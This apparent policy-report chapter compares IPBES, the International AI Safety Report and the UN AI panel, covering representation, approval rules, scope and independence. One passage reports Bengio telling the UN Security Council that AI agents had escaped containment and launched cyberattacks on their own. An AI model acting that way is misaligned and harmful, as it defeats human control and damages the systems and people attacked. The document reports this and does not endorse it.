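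The Busan agreement gave IPBES four jobs. It would assess existing knowledge, as the IPCC does, but it would also encourage new research, help governments design policy, and build capacity by training people and strengthening institutions. For many developing countries, the training mattered as much as the reports, because a country with few ecologists gains little from the right to nominate authors.

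Hrabanski and Pesche, of the French agricultural research centre CIRAD, compare IPBES with the IPCC and with earlier biodiversity assessments. They associate IPBES's openness to other kinds of knowledge with the growing influence of Indigenous peoples and developing countries in international negotiations. If they are right, IPBES included more people partly because those people had gained enough influence to demand it.

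### Equal seats, unequal author teams

The plenary, which had 153 member governments by February 2026, makes decisions and elects two smaller bodies. The Bureau's ten members represent their regions and oversee administration. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel's 25 members serve as individuals for three years and oversee the science, including the choice of authors. Each of the UN's five regional groups gets two seats on the Bureau and five on the expert panel.

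Each regional group has five of the panel's 25 seats, regardless of its population or number of countries. The Asia-Pacific group contains more than half of the world's population but has as many seats as Eastern Europe. The two groups that cover Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand together hold ten seats but contain only about a quarter of the UN's member states.

The plenary does not fill author teams by the same formula. An outside review, IPBES's *Report on the review of the Platform* (2019), gives the make-up of each group in percentages:

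| Group | Western Europe and others | Eastern Europe | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Latin America and Caribbean | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Expert panel | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Task force on Indigenous and local knowledge | 25 | 12 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 46 |
| Global assessment | 36 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Pollination assessment | 44 | 5 | 14 | 15 | 22 | 36 |
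| Land degradation assessment | 49 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 13 | 33 |

About half of the experts on the 2019 global assessment came from Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The comparable share for the IPCC's sixth assessment was 38%, although the two counts may define an expert's origin differently.

IPBES also ran four regional assessments before the global one, and these had a much larger effect on who took part. Africans made up 81% of the experts on the Africa assessment, compared with 13% on the global one. The balance between regional and global assessments was already in dispute at the 2016 plenary, where an observer told Third World Network that concentrating on global assessments would favour Northern experts and push local knowledge aside. The figures support the concern about Northern experts but don't show whether local knowledge was pushed aside.

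Women made up 22% of governments' nominees but 37% of the experts IPBES selected. Either the selectors favoured women or other organisations nominated more of them.

The balance between disciplines was harder to correct. One person told the reviewers that environment ministries tend to nominate taxonomists and other traditional biodiversity scientists because those are the people they know. The reviewers found gaps in expertise in the social sciences, economics, agriculture, urban issues and the sea. They also warned that choosing people by region and gender had produced groups that looked balanced but lacked some of the skills an assessment needed, which could eventually damage IPBES's credibility.

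A second outside review, *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025), counted 17 men and eight women on the expert panel, the same 32% share of women as in 2019. The Bureau had one woman among its ten members. Of the 25 panel members, 24 had a background in natural science and two had expertise in Indigenous and local knowledge. Regional balance has lasted because a rule fixes each region's number of seats, but balance by gender and discipline is only an aim, which each region can leave to the others to meet. The plenary elected a new panel in February 2026.

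### Training people to take part

Norway paid for a unit to support IPBES's capacity-building work. The best-known part of that work is a fellowship that places early-career researchers in author teams. The first intake brought 49 fellows from 37 countries into six assessments. IPBES also ran training workshops, including one programme for 71 people in Africa, and webinars that drew 150 to 200 people each.

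Fellows learn how an assessment works by helping to write one, which makes them obvious candidates for later author teams. However, the 2019 reviewers found that nearly all the training supported the assessments and almost none helped countries use the results. In 2025, Stott and colleagues heard a similar complaint that delegates got too little help preparing for plenary sessions.

Nobody has yet shown how much the training has changed who writes or uses the reports. Almost 80% of the indicators for IPBES's work on capacity, knowledge and policy support measured activity, such as the number of workshops held. For 2026–27, the plenary has added a more useful indicator, the number of former fellows who go on to roles in intergovernmental science panels.

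### How unpublished knowledge enters an assessment

IPBES learns about indigenous and local knowledge from several kinds of people. Some use the knowledge themselves, such as a herder who can tell from the plants in a pasture how heavily animals have grazed it. Others in a community can explain its knowledge more broadly, and outside researchers, often anthropologists, may have studied it for years. The plenary approved a procedure for working with all of them in 2017.

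Communities first take part during scoping, when IPBES decides what an assessment will cover. They help set questions for the authors. After the plenary approves the assessment, the authors look for evidence in community reports and other material outside journals. IPBES also brings authors and knowledge holders together at a dialogue workshop, which sometimes includes a visit to a community. A support unit at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, writes a report on the discussion, and chapter authors draw examples from it. Knowledge holders can also join a chapter as contributing authors.

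Communities then review the drafts, often at another workshop because comment forms in English work less well for them than for academics. When the assessment is finished, IPBES shares the findings with them through webinars and collections of relevant material.

Participants should give free, prior and informed consent, which means they learn beforehand how authors want to use their knowledge and can refuse. This protects them from disrespect and from practical harm. For example, if a report revealed where a valuable medicinal plant grows, collectors might strip the site.

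The 2019 global assessment found that 72% of the indicators Indigenous peoples and local communities use to track nature showed deterioration. IPBES could not have reached this finding without evidence from those communities. One such indicator might be how far people must walk to gather a wild fruit, which satellites do not record. The figure comes from case studies rather than a random sample, and communities may pay more attention to what is getting worse, so it does not mean that 72% of nature on their lands is in decline. The same assessment found that nature was generally declining more slowly on Indigenous peoples' lands than elsewhere.

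IPBES had promised a "participatory mechanism", a standing way for communities to take part, and had discussed it since 2013. By early 2019 it still did not exist, and the reviewers warned that the delay was putting communities' trust at risk. They also objected to treating Indigenous and local knowledge as one thing. IPBES had concentrated on Indigenous peoples and largely neglected the practical knowledge of people such as farmers and reserve managers.

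Indigenous peoples and local communities have more influence over IPBES's evidence than over its decisions. They attend the plenary as observers, alongside companies, universities and campaign groups. Indigenous participants told IPBES in 2015 that they would speak for themselves as holders of knowledge and rights, not as one more interest group. The 2019 reviewers heard that some people opposed giving these communities seats on the expert panel because it might weaken IPBES's scientific credibility. By late 2025, neither the panel nor the fellowship programme had included a representative of Indigenous peoples and local communities.

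Money, visas and language also keep people away. IPBES pays for workshop participants from eligible countries, but its rules make it hard to support those from developed countries, such as Sámi reindeer herders in Norway. In the survey for the 2025 review, 89% of respondents agreed that IPBES recognises and respects Indigenous and local knowledge, and 78% agreed that it treats regions and knowledge systems in a balanced way. Most of the 195 respondents were already on IPBES mailing lists, so these figures are weak evidence about communities that have never heard of it.

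### "Ecosystem services" or "nature's contributions to people"

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment had popularised the term "ecosystem services" for what people get from nature, such as clean water and pollination. The term is in IPBES's full name, but some governments disliked it from the start. Bolivia in particular objected to language that treated nature as a supplier of services. It took two rounds of negotiation to agree on a conceptual framework, which consists of the diagram and definitions that all IPBES authors share. The version governments adopted in December 2013 put "Mother Earth" alongside the scientific terms.

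In January 2018 Sandra Díaz and colleagues, many of them senior IPBES experts, proposed a replacement for the concept of ecosystem services in *Assessing nature's contributions to people*, an article in *Science*. They argued that work on ecosystem services had come mainly from ecology and economics, and had failed to engage much of social science or Indigenous and local knowledge. They defined nature's contributions to people as all the ways living nature improves or worsens people's quality of life, including disease carried by mosquitoes as well as pollination by bees.

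The older approach put cultural services, such as recreation and spiritual experience, in a category of their own. Díaz and colleagues argued that culture is part of every category. Salmon is food, for instance, but for some peoples catching and sharing it is also part of who they are. Díaz and colleagues proposed 18 general categories for comparing places, and a second approach that uses a community's own categories, even if these do not separate people from nature.

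Longtime ecosystem services researchers quickly objected. Leon Braat, the editor of *Ecosystem Services*, published five reasons why the journal would not have accepted the article. Rudolf de Groot, Robert Costanza and others replied that ecosystem services *are* nature's contributions to people. They argued that their field already covered culture and values that cannot be priced. Critics also worried that a new name would confuse governments that had only recently begun to use the old one.

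Díaz and colleagues believed the choice of words affected whether Indigenous peoples and social scientists would see the assessments as theirs. Their critics feared losing an established vocabulary for no scientific gain. In Cash and colleagues' terms, Díaz and colleagues were mainly defending legitimacy, and their critics salience. The 2019 reviewers welcomed the new concept as an achievement of social scientists in IPBES, but noted a warning that such work should not "run ahead" of what governments had agreed.

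The change of name made little difference to the headline conclusions. In 2005 the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment found that people were degrading or unsustainably using 15 of the 24 services it examined. The 2019 global assessment found that 14 of its 18 categories of contributions had declined since 1970. Both found that food production had risen while many of the natural processes that regulate water, soil and pests had weakened. The comparison is only rough because the categories and measures differ.

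The broader thinking behind the new term had more effect on what IPBES chose to study. Its 2022 assessment of the values of nature covered how people live from, with, in and as nature, and only living from nature fits easily into a list of services.

### What the 2019 review changed

Ten outside experts carried out the 2019 review, coordinated by the International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations. They used a survey and interviews, and produced 45 findings and 36 recommendations. They admired the volume and quality of the assessments but judged policy support to be the weakest of IPBES's four functions. Only 59% of the government officials who answered the survey thought IPBES met governments' need for policy-relevant knowledge.

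The reviewers blamed this partly on an overly cautious reading of "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They wanted summaries to set out policy options, including doing nothing, and the consequences of each. They also wanted policymakers and practitioners to help design assessments from the start. They and their coordinators made the same case in a journal article, *The 2019 review of IPBES and future priorities* (Stevance, Bridgewater and colleagues), whose subtitle includes the phrase "reaching beyond assessment".

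Another complaint was that the expert panel, which governments had created to keep science apart from politics, did most of its business jointly with the Bureau, the other elected body. Some people suspected that this allowed interference in the assessments, although the reviewers had no firm proof. They recommended a simpler structure and more independence for the co-chairs of each assessment.

IPBES kept both bodies. Stott and colleagues report that it has separated their duties more clearly as part of the reform, though some confusion remains about who is responsible for what. IPBES first tried meetings between authors and national focal points in 2018, and they are now a regular part of an assessment. The plenary has also given governments extra chances to review some draft summaries.

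Evidence that IPBES's work is used has grown, though most of it comes from people with an interest in showing this. By October 2025, a public database held 617 voluntary reports of IPBES work influencing a decision or event. Among the more specific cases, IPBES assessments led the EU to update its list of invasive species, and the global assessment's account of what drives biodiversity loss informed the Global Biodiversity Framework, which governments agreed in 2022.

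### Windhoek and Manchester

Governments approve IPBES summaries line by line, as they do at the IPCC. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, notes that passages on the rights of Indigenous peoples can lead to intense debate over single words. Until recently, though, IPBES sessions were calmer than the IPCC's.

In December 2024, IPBES delegates met in Windhoek, Namibia, with two summaries to approve at the same meeting. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–16 December 2024* (2024) describes a week of night sessions. 165 experts had produced the first summary, on the links between biodiversity, water, food and health. Governments had already had three chances to comment on the drafts, but they still fought over meat consumption, farm subsidies and trade. Some developing countries disliked the label "food first" for a scenario in which prioritizing food production above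 all else harms the environment. The talks took about twice the 16 hours planned, and many authors had to leave before the end.

Delegates had expected more trouble over the second summary, on the deep social and economic changes needed to protect nature, because it discussed capitalism and colonialism. A working group finished it on time, but Brazil reopened it in the final plenary. Brazil's only delegate had been unable to attend both working groups and had warned on the first day that he might reopen it. He proposed changes to several passages on trade and consumption and wanted one paragraph deleted.

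Luxembourg, which also had a single delegate, replied that red lines "come from science". After closed-door talks, governments accepted four changes. One changed the summary's wording on harmful subsidies from "repurposing" them to "eliminating, phasing out, or reforming" them. The changes were smaller than many people had feared, but the EU spoke of "a loss of trust".

Brazil's complaint about small delegations was fair, and Brazil is also one of the world's largest exporters of beef and soya, with much to lose from new trade measures. Equal regional seats on the expert panel could not resolve either issue. They give a region influence over the choice of authors, but a government with one delegate still has to choose between meetings held at the same time.

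The next session, in Manchester in February 2026, went better. Delegates had only one summary to approve, on business and biodiversity. Global Land Programme's *IPBES Business and Biodiversity Assessment Report recognizes two key GLP contributors* reports that 79 experts worked on it. Delegates argued over references to the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples, and over whether to show which industries receive environmentally harmful finance, but nobody reopened the text in plenary. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026) also records a complaint from the Democratic Republic of the Congo that some working group sessions had been in English only. Governments plan to consider the next session's two summaries one after the other.

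IPBES produced the business report on a fast track, in a little over two years instead of the usual four. Two earlier fast-track assessments, finished in 2016, kept the usual two rounds of outside review, but the fast-track procedure now has only one. Stott and colleagues found that the shorter timetable also left authors less time to exchange ideas and bring in other kinds of knowledge. Workshops with communities take months to arrange, so they are among the first things to be cut back when an assessment has to be quick.

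### What a body on AI could borrow

An AI assessment body would also miss much of what people know if it read only research papers. Content moderators know which harmful posts an automated filter lets through. Speakers of a language with little text online notice when a chatbot gives them worse medical advice than it gives in English. Staff at a benefits office learn how often an automated system wrongly stops a payment and how long the error takes to fix. Much of this resembles the practitioners' knowledge that the 2019 reviewers thought IPBES had neglected.

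The workshop report may be the most useful part of the IPBES approach to copy. Authors can cite it and reviewers can check it, which they cannot do with anecdotes told in a meeting. An AI body could hold such workshops while it is still choosing its questions, let participants review drafts in their own languages, and bring the results back to them. It could also reserve seats by region, but judging by the IPBES expert panel, it would need equally firm rules on disciplines to keep computer scientists from filling nearly all of them.

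Indigenous peoples differ in several ways from the groups affected by AI. They have recognised rights and their own representative bodies, including a forum that speaks for them at IPBES. Some workers have unions, but people refused a loan by an algorithm may not know about each other, so somebody would have to choose who speaks for them. That choice could be as contentious as the choice of experts.

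Knowledge of a forest may build up over generations and stay useful for decades, but a developer can replace an AI system between the workshop and the report. Testimony would therefore be most useful on matters that change more slowly, such as whether people can appeal against an automated decision, and least useful on the error rate of a particular model.

Consent would also work differently for AI. IPBES asks for consent to protect communities from people who might exploit their knowledge. In AI, a company could use a confidentiality agreement to stop its moderators from talking, and an agency that bought a faulty system has reasons to keep quiet. An AI body would need to let workers speak anonymously and to check an agency's account against those of the people it serves. None of these witnesses could say much about harms that have not happened yet. Finding out whether a new model would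 help someone make a biological weapon, for example, takes laboratory tests.

All of this costs money that IPBES is struggling to find. It spends $7–8 million a year but has recently received between $4 million and $7 million. On current trends, its reserves will run out around 2028. It could save money by holding fewer and smaller in-person meetings.

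## The International AI Safety Report: independent experts without government approval

An IPBES assessment takes more than two years even on the fast track, and governments then approve its summary line by line. By contrast, the first full edition of the AI Safety Report appeared less than 15 months after governments asked for it, and none of them could change or block a sentence. The tradeoff is that governments have committed to very little, and readers have to trust a chair who picks the writers and makes the final decisions on the text.

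### From Bletchley to the second edition

In November 2023, governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support an international report on the science of advanced AI. Britain, the host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to produce it. In February 2024 the British government published rules for the project and named an advisory panel, with nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. The government's press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, says the IPCC and similar bodies inspired the rules.

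The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. The field then moved too fast for a yearly schedule, so a "key update" on capabilities came out in October 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) and another on safeguards and risk management in November (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The second full edition came out in February 2026.

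| Edition | Contributing experts | Countries nominating panel members | Writers | Writers at institutions outside Europe and North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 | 17 | 2 |
| First, January 2025 | 96 | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Second, February 2026 | over 100 | 29 | 33 | 1 |

The last two columns are counts from the published contributor lists. They include the lead writers and, in the first two editions, the scientific lead, but not Bengio or the senior advisers.

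### Who has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules that give the chair final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including its wording. Unlike at the IPCC, governments do not nominate the writers. The rules formally covered only the interim version and the first full edition, but Bengio and colleagues describe much the same arrangement in 2026.

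Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country nominates one person. Under the rules, Bengio chairs the panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The UK government's membership page, *International AI Safety Report*, listed 28 national members in July 2025, about half of whom worked for a ministry or another government body. Others were professors, and Japan's was the chief technology officer of Sony. Members are also supposed to promote the findings at home. In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, described the role as a conduit to the country's AI experts.

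A secretariat recruits the writers, advises Bengio on whom to choose, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. Nine of the 14 staff named in the 2026 edition work at Britain's AI Security Institute. The other five are at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

When panel members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat look for a consensus, and if they cannot find one, Bengio decides. Members then see a near-final version and can have their differing views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Only Seoighe recorded a differing view in the interim version's appendix. He found the general tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers might think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted the next edition to cover regulation, the effects of generative AI on education and democracy, and human rights assessments, whose absence he called a significant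 omission. The contents pages of the two later editions list no section for differing views.

At the IPCC, a government may drop its objection to avoid having it recorded in a footnote. Members of the AI panel cannot delay the report, so a footnote there only records that a member disagreed and was overruled.

The rules allow sources that have not been peer-reviewed because the field is "developing at pace", though writers should cite only high-quality sources and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. The IPCC's glacier error shows the danger of relying on unreviewed sources. But a journal can easily take longer to publish a test of an AI model than the developer takes to replace the model, so banning such sources would leave the writers with little to say about the newest systems.

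The rules also forbid policy recommendations, which makes it easier for China, the EU and Saudi Arabia to have nominees on the same panel without agreeing on how to regulate AI. The report has not always followed this rule. The interim version's conclusion gave very general advice, stating that the precautionary principle implied "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into addressing the risks.

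### What Bengio gave up for speed

An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years. Even the special report on 1.5°C, which governments wanted quickly, took almost three years from invitation to approval. The second AI Safety Report took 12 months from the start of planning in February 2025 to publication. Bengio and colleagues explain this speed as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

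Even this schedule was too slow for some findings. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model, which did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It also made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a two-page note telling readers to read the risk assessments with these results in mind. As chair, he could hardly have done this on his own authority if governments had already approved the text sentence by sentence.

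The effects of working quickly show most clearly in the interim version. In a closing note, Bengio acknowledged that the team had covered some important issues only briefly or not at all, and said the global "AI divide" and the environment needed more space. He also wanted the next edition to draw on more research and to be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were. He had excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest, and had consulted only a few civil society organisations. The organisations thanked for comments were all based in Britain, and one was the government's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called.

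Later editions had much wider review. The 2026 edition lists 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations as reviewers, including groups from Kenya, Rwanda and India. But it does not print their comments or the writers' replies, so outsiders could not use it to trace an error through the review the way they traced the IPCC's glacier claim.

Five of the reviewing organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute, also employed someone on the writing team.

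A 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, written after a workshop that summer, judged that the British-led project had achieved a lot in a short time. That seems right, but the project was fast partly because it skipped steps that let outsiders check the work.

### A scope that has narrowed

From the start, Bengio's team limited the report to the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report therefore leaves out most of the AI that governments buy or regulate, such as narrow systems that score loan applications, and it does not try to weigh the benefits.

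The first full edition went well beyond catastrophic risks. It had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the AI divide, the gap between countries that do AI research and countries that do not. The 2026 edition has no separate sections on these topics and concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It keeps a section on jobs and adds one on human autonomy. The AI divide thus lost the section it had had since the interim version, although Bengio had singled it out in 2024 as needing more attention. The 2026 edition also leaves human rights, the subject of Seoighe's objection, to others.

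Bengio and colleagues write that they narrowed the report's scope after extensive consultation. They argue that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the broader UN AI panel. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for the summits in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo that Bengio co-signed. They argue that no other forum concentrates on the most capable systems, but concede that a focus on safety alone may look too negative.

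The division of labour is sensible, but it makes the report less relevant to many of the countries it is meant to reach. According to the report, fewer than 10% of people probably use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A minister there may reasonably care more about getting access to AI than about whether the newest model can help design a pathogen, although a pandemic would also reach countries that use little AI. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, argued in a foreword to the 2026 edition that safety is closely tied to inclusion for the Global South, and called for fair access to computing power and data.

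### One host and one chair

Britain commissioned the report, chose its chair, provides most of its secretariat and owns the copyright. A British minister has signed a foreword to every edition, usually alongside one from the country hosting the next summit. So many readers see it as a British product. Ali (2025) calls it a "U.K. government report" in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, an article about Princeton's own contributors.

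The AI Security Institute, which hosts the secretariat, also tests AI models and publishes research on their risks. It therefore helps run an assessment of a field in which it is a leading source of evidence.

Bengio replies that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence. On its *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, the UK government goes further and denies any industry or government influence over the content. This is too strong, since it also praises the "valuable input" of industry leaders there, and the panel includes many officials. It would be fairer to say that companies and governments had influence but no control. The page also records an agreement that Britain would provide the secretariat until countries found "a suitable long-term international home". The secretariat had not moved when the 2026 edition appeared a year later.

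Bengio's own views are also well known. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks on their own, and that the Council faced "an unprecedented threat" (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He also co-chairs the UN AI panel, and warned in its press release for the July report that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm (quoted in Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). A reader who thinks these fears are exaggerated might expect the report to exaggerate them too.

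The InterAcademy Council proposed balancing strong views with people who disagree, and Bengio has appointed some. The 2026 contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. But Bengio, as chair, also chooses the people meant to balance his views. An IPCC co-chair with equally firm opinions would share the leadership with someone from another country and work with authors picked by a bureau.

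### The writers and their evidence

Of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 edition, 30 worked at institutions in Europe or North America, and roughly two-thirds of the team worked at American or British ones. Two were independent, and one, Kwan Yee Ng, worked at Concordia AI in Beijing. The writing team has almost doubled since 2024, but the number of writers at institutions outside Europe and North America has fallen from two to one.

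This is far below the IPCC's 42% of authors at Global South institutions, and even below its 11% in 1990. The lists show where people work, not their citizenship, but workplace matters here because someone in Nairobi or São Paulo is more likely to see how AI systems fail in local languages and institutions.

The list also leans towards people who work on risks from advanced AI. About 18 of the writers were at universities or public research institutes and 12 at think tanks and other research organisations, several of which exist mainly to study those risks. People who choose this work know the evidence well, but they are also more likely than most researchers to think the risks are serious.

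By contrast, 14 of the 29 countries that nominated members of the advisory panel for 2026 are in the Global South, not counting Israel and South Korea. They include China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Four of the 24 senior advisers work in Brazil, Chile or China. But as at the IPCC, people who comment on a draft have less say than those who write it. The IPCC requires at least one developing-country author per team, and the AI Safety Report has not published even that minimum.

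AI companies produce much of the evidence that the report's writers assess. The interim version marks with an asterisk any reference published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors at AI companies. Of the first 80 references, 30 have an asterisk. Those 80 mostly concern what models can do and how developers build them, so the share may be lower in the chapters on social harms. But the asterisks also undercount company research, because they leave out conference papers by company researchers, such as OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3.

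Relying on AI companies for evidence is hard to avoid, because only the developer can see how people use its model or test it before release. When Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks, they rely on security analyses by AI companies, and outsiders cannot check the underlying logs. Marking such sources helps readers see where a claim comes from, but it cannot reveal a test that a company ran and chose not to publish.

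Since 2025, companies have also reviewed the drafts. The first list of company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The 2026 list added OpenAI but included no Chinese developer. There is good reason to include companies, since they can correct factual errors about their own products, but readers cannot see what other changes they requested.

### What governments did with it

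The report was written for the summits, and Bengio's team presented the first full edition in Paris in February 2025, but France had other priorities by then. A commentary in The Straits Times said organisers had relegated AI risk to "backrooms and side discussions", chiefly under American pressure. According to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*, the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe. Britain, which hosted the report, also refused, partly because it thought the declaration did too little on national security.

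The second edition was meant to inform the New Delhi summit, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* recounts that delegates from over 100 countries attended and that the stated aim was to shift the conversation towards "demonstrable impact". The report reached more governments than before, but Brookings (2026) saw the summit as a move away from AI safety as the organising theme and towards adoption and development.

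Some signs suggest that the report is used elsewhere. The British government published the 2025 executive summary in all six official UN languages. Australia's industry department hosts summaries of the 2026 edition and at least one update, the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), and names the Australians who contributed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the second edition alongside the UN AI panel's first report. These examples show that officials and analysts read the report, but not that any government changed a policy because of it.

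The difference from climate exists partly because IPCC findings go into a treaty process. The same governments return to the same questions each year, so they can write a number like 45% into a decision. AI has no such treaty. Each summit's host largely sets the agenda, so a report that suited the Bletchley summit may not suit the one in New Delhi.

### The American exit and the case for expert control

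The United States declined to back the second edition. It had nominated panel members for the first two versions, and a Commerce Department official was still on the panel list in July 2025. The 2026 list has 29 countries, the original 30 without the United States. Bengio said the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

The US government gave no public reason at the time. It may have disliked the content, or it may have been pulling back from international bodies generally. The second explanation fits less well with its endorsement of the New Delhi declaration later that month. However, a voluntary declaration about AI adoption is easier to support than a report on the dangers of products made largely by American companies.

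The American exit was embarrassing but could not stop publication, which is the best argument for leaving the final text to experts. In Berlin in 2014, a few governments removed figures that nobody had shown to be wrong. This would be more likely in an approval session on AI, because a few companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and their home governments have a strong interest in how an assessment describes them. Approval would also take too long for a yearly report.

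The AI Safety Report may have lost less by doing without government approval than the IPCC's defenders would expect. The usual argument for approval is that governments are less likely to use findings they have not agreed to, but the United States left the IPCC even though it had agreed to the panel's summaries. Backing the AI Safety Report also commits a government to little, since the 2026 edition states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

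Expert control has a more serious drawback for countries with few researchers. Saint Lucia can send a delegate to an IPCC session to argue for a sentence about small islands, but it has no nominee on the AI Safety Report's panel, and neither do more than 160 other UN members. Countries with a nominee can object, but Bengio settles disputes, even over his own choice of scope or writers. Buchanan and Keohane would want an institution with that much discretion to justify its controversial choices in public and let critics contest them. Bengio's team has partly done so by publishing the rules and explaining why it narrowed the scope. Without giving any government a veto, it could go further by inviting nominations for writers from every country and publishing the review comments with replies.

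## How the UN's AI panel was designed and appointed

Every UN member could vote on the UN AI panel, whereas more than 160 of them have no nominee on the advisory panel of the AI Safety Report. Governments spent eight months of 2025 negotiating what other powers they should have over the UN panel. Under the text they agreed, they can influence who sits on the panel and decide whether it continues, but they have almost no say in what it writes.

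The High-Level Advisory Body on AI proposed a scientific panel and a global policy dialogue in its 2024 report. In September 2024, governments accepted both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The Compact called for the panel to be independent and multidisciplinary but left its structure to later talks. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain chaired those talks as co-facilitators, starting in January 2025.

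### How much say governments should have

The Group of 77 and China (G77), which negotiates for 134 developing countries, wanted governments to run the panel. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), delivered on 19 February, supported a model "akin to the IPCC". Government representatives would form a plenary and elect a bureau, and independent scientists would staff the working groups. The G77 also wanted the panel to be able to commission studies where research was missing, particularly on developing countries.

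The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the co-facilitators' first outline, did not include a plenary for the panel. It proposed open nominations and a selection committee to oversee the choice of experts. In March the G77 "strongly" rejected the committee, which it thought unnecessary if governments elected the bureau. The G77 argued that the panel had to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility, and that this required defined roles for states and scientists. It also asked for fellowships or training, citing the IPCC and IPBES as precedents.

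Oweke, who negotiated for the G77, says Northern governments "fervently opposed" any channel through which states might influence the panel. Oweke describes the bloc's aim as a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative guidance, plus more involvement in nominations. The bloc asked for much more in its February and March statements, so either it lowered its demands during the talks or Oweke's summary of them is generous. It did not ask in either statement for governments to approve the reports, although a plenary modelled on the IPCC's could easily have taken on that role.

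The two sides agreed more readily on limiting the influence of other groups. Both wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies and to have UN agencies provide only administrative and logistical support. Oweke explains that these agencies compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to expand their mandates at the expense of other agencies.

The International Chamber of Commerce had a different view of independence. It welcomed a disclosure rule but wanted the panel to include private-sector experts, since many AI breakthroughs come from companies (ICC, 2025).

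Outside groups had few chances to make such arguments. Rights groups, academics and companies took part only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time, according to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025).

### From the first draft to resolution 79/325

The co-facilitators first proposed a committee for each side. CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society, summarises the draft of 19 March in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Under this draft, the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to oversee the reports, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to them. The UN's five regional groups would have equal numbers of advisers.

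The next draft, of 15 May, came closest to what the G77 wanted. It proposed a single panel of 40 experts and a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The plenary would meet twice a year and discuss the panel's work, though it would not approve the panel's reports. It would also elect half of the 20-member committee that appointed the experts, and the Secretary-General would choose the other half.

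Three weeks later, the UN draft of 4 June dropped both the plenary and the appointment committee. Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, reported on 17 June that the G77 and China could not support the current draft. Global Partners Digital also disliked it and called the new appointment process "state-centric". That description fits poorly, because the change took the choice of experts away from a committee half of whose members would have been elected by states and gave it to the Secretary-General.

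The UN draft of 24 June still left out the plenary but offered developing countries more in other ways. It added a paragraph on how UN agencies should help countries build AI skills, and a reference to high-performance computing. It also increased the panel's updates to the General Assembly, at which governments can give their views, from one a year to as many as two. This sequence suggests the G77 gave up the plenary partly in return for capacity-building, though the drafts do not record who asked for which change.

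On 17 July the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), circulated what they called the final draft under a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. They set the deadline for 1 p.m. the next day. The text governments adopted in August differs from this draft in several places, so they evidently did not accept the draft unchanged.

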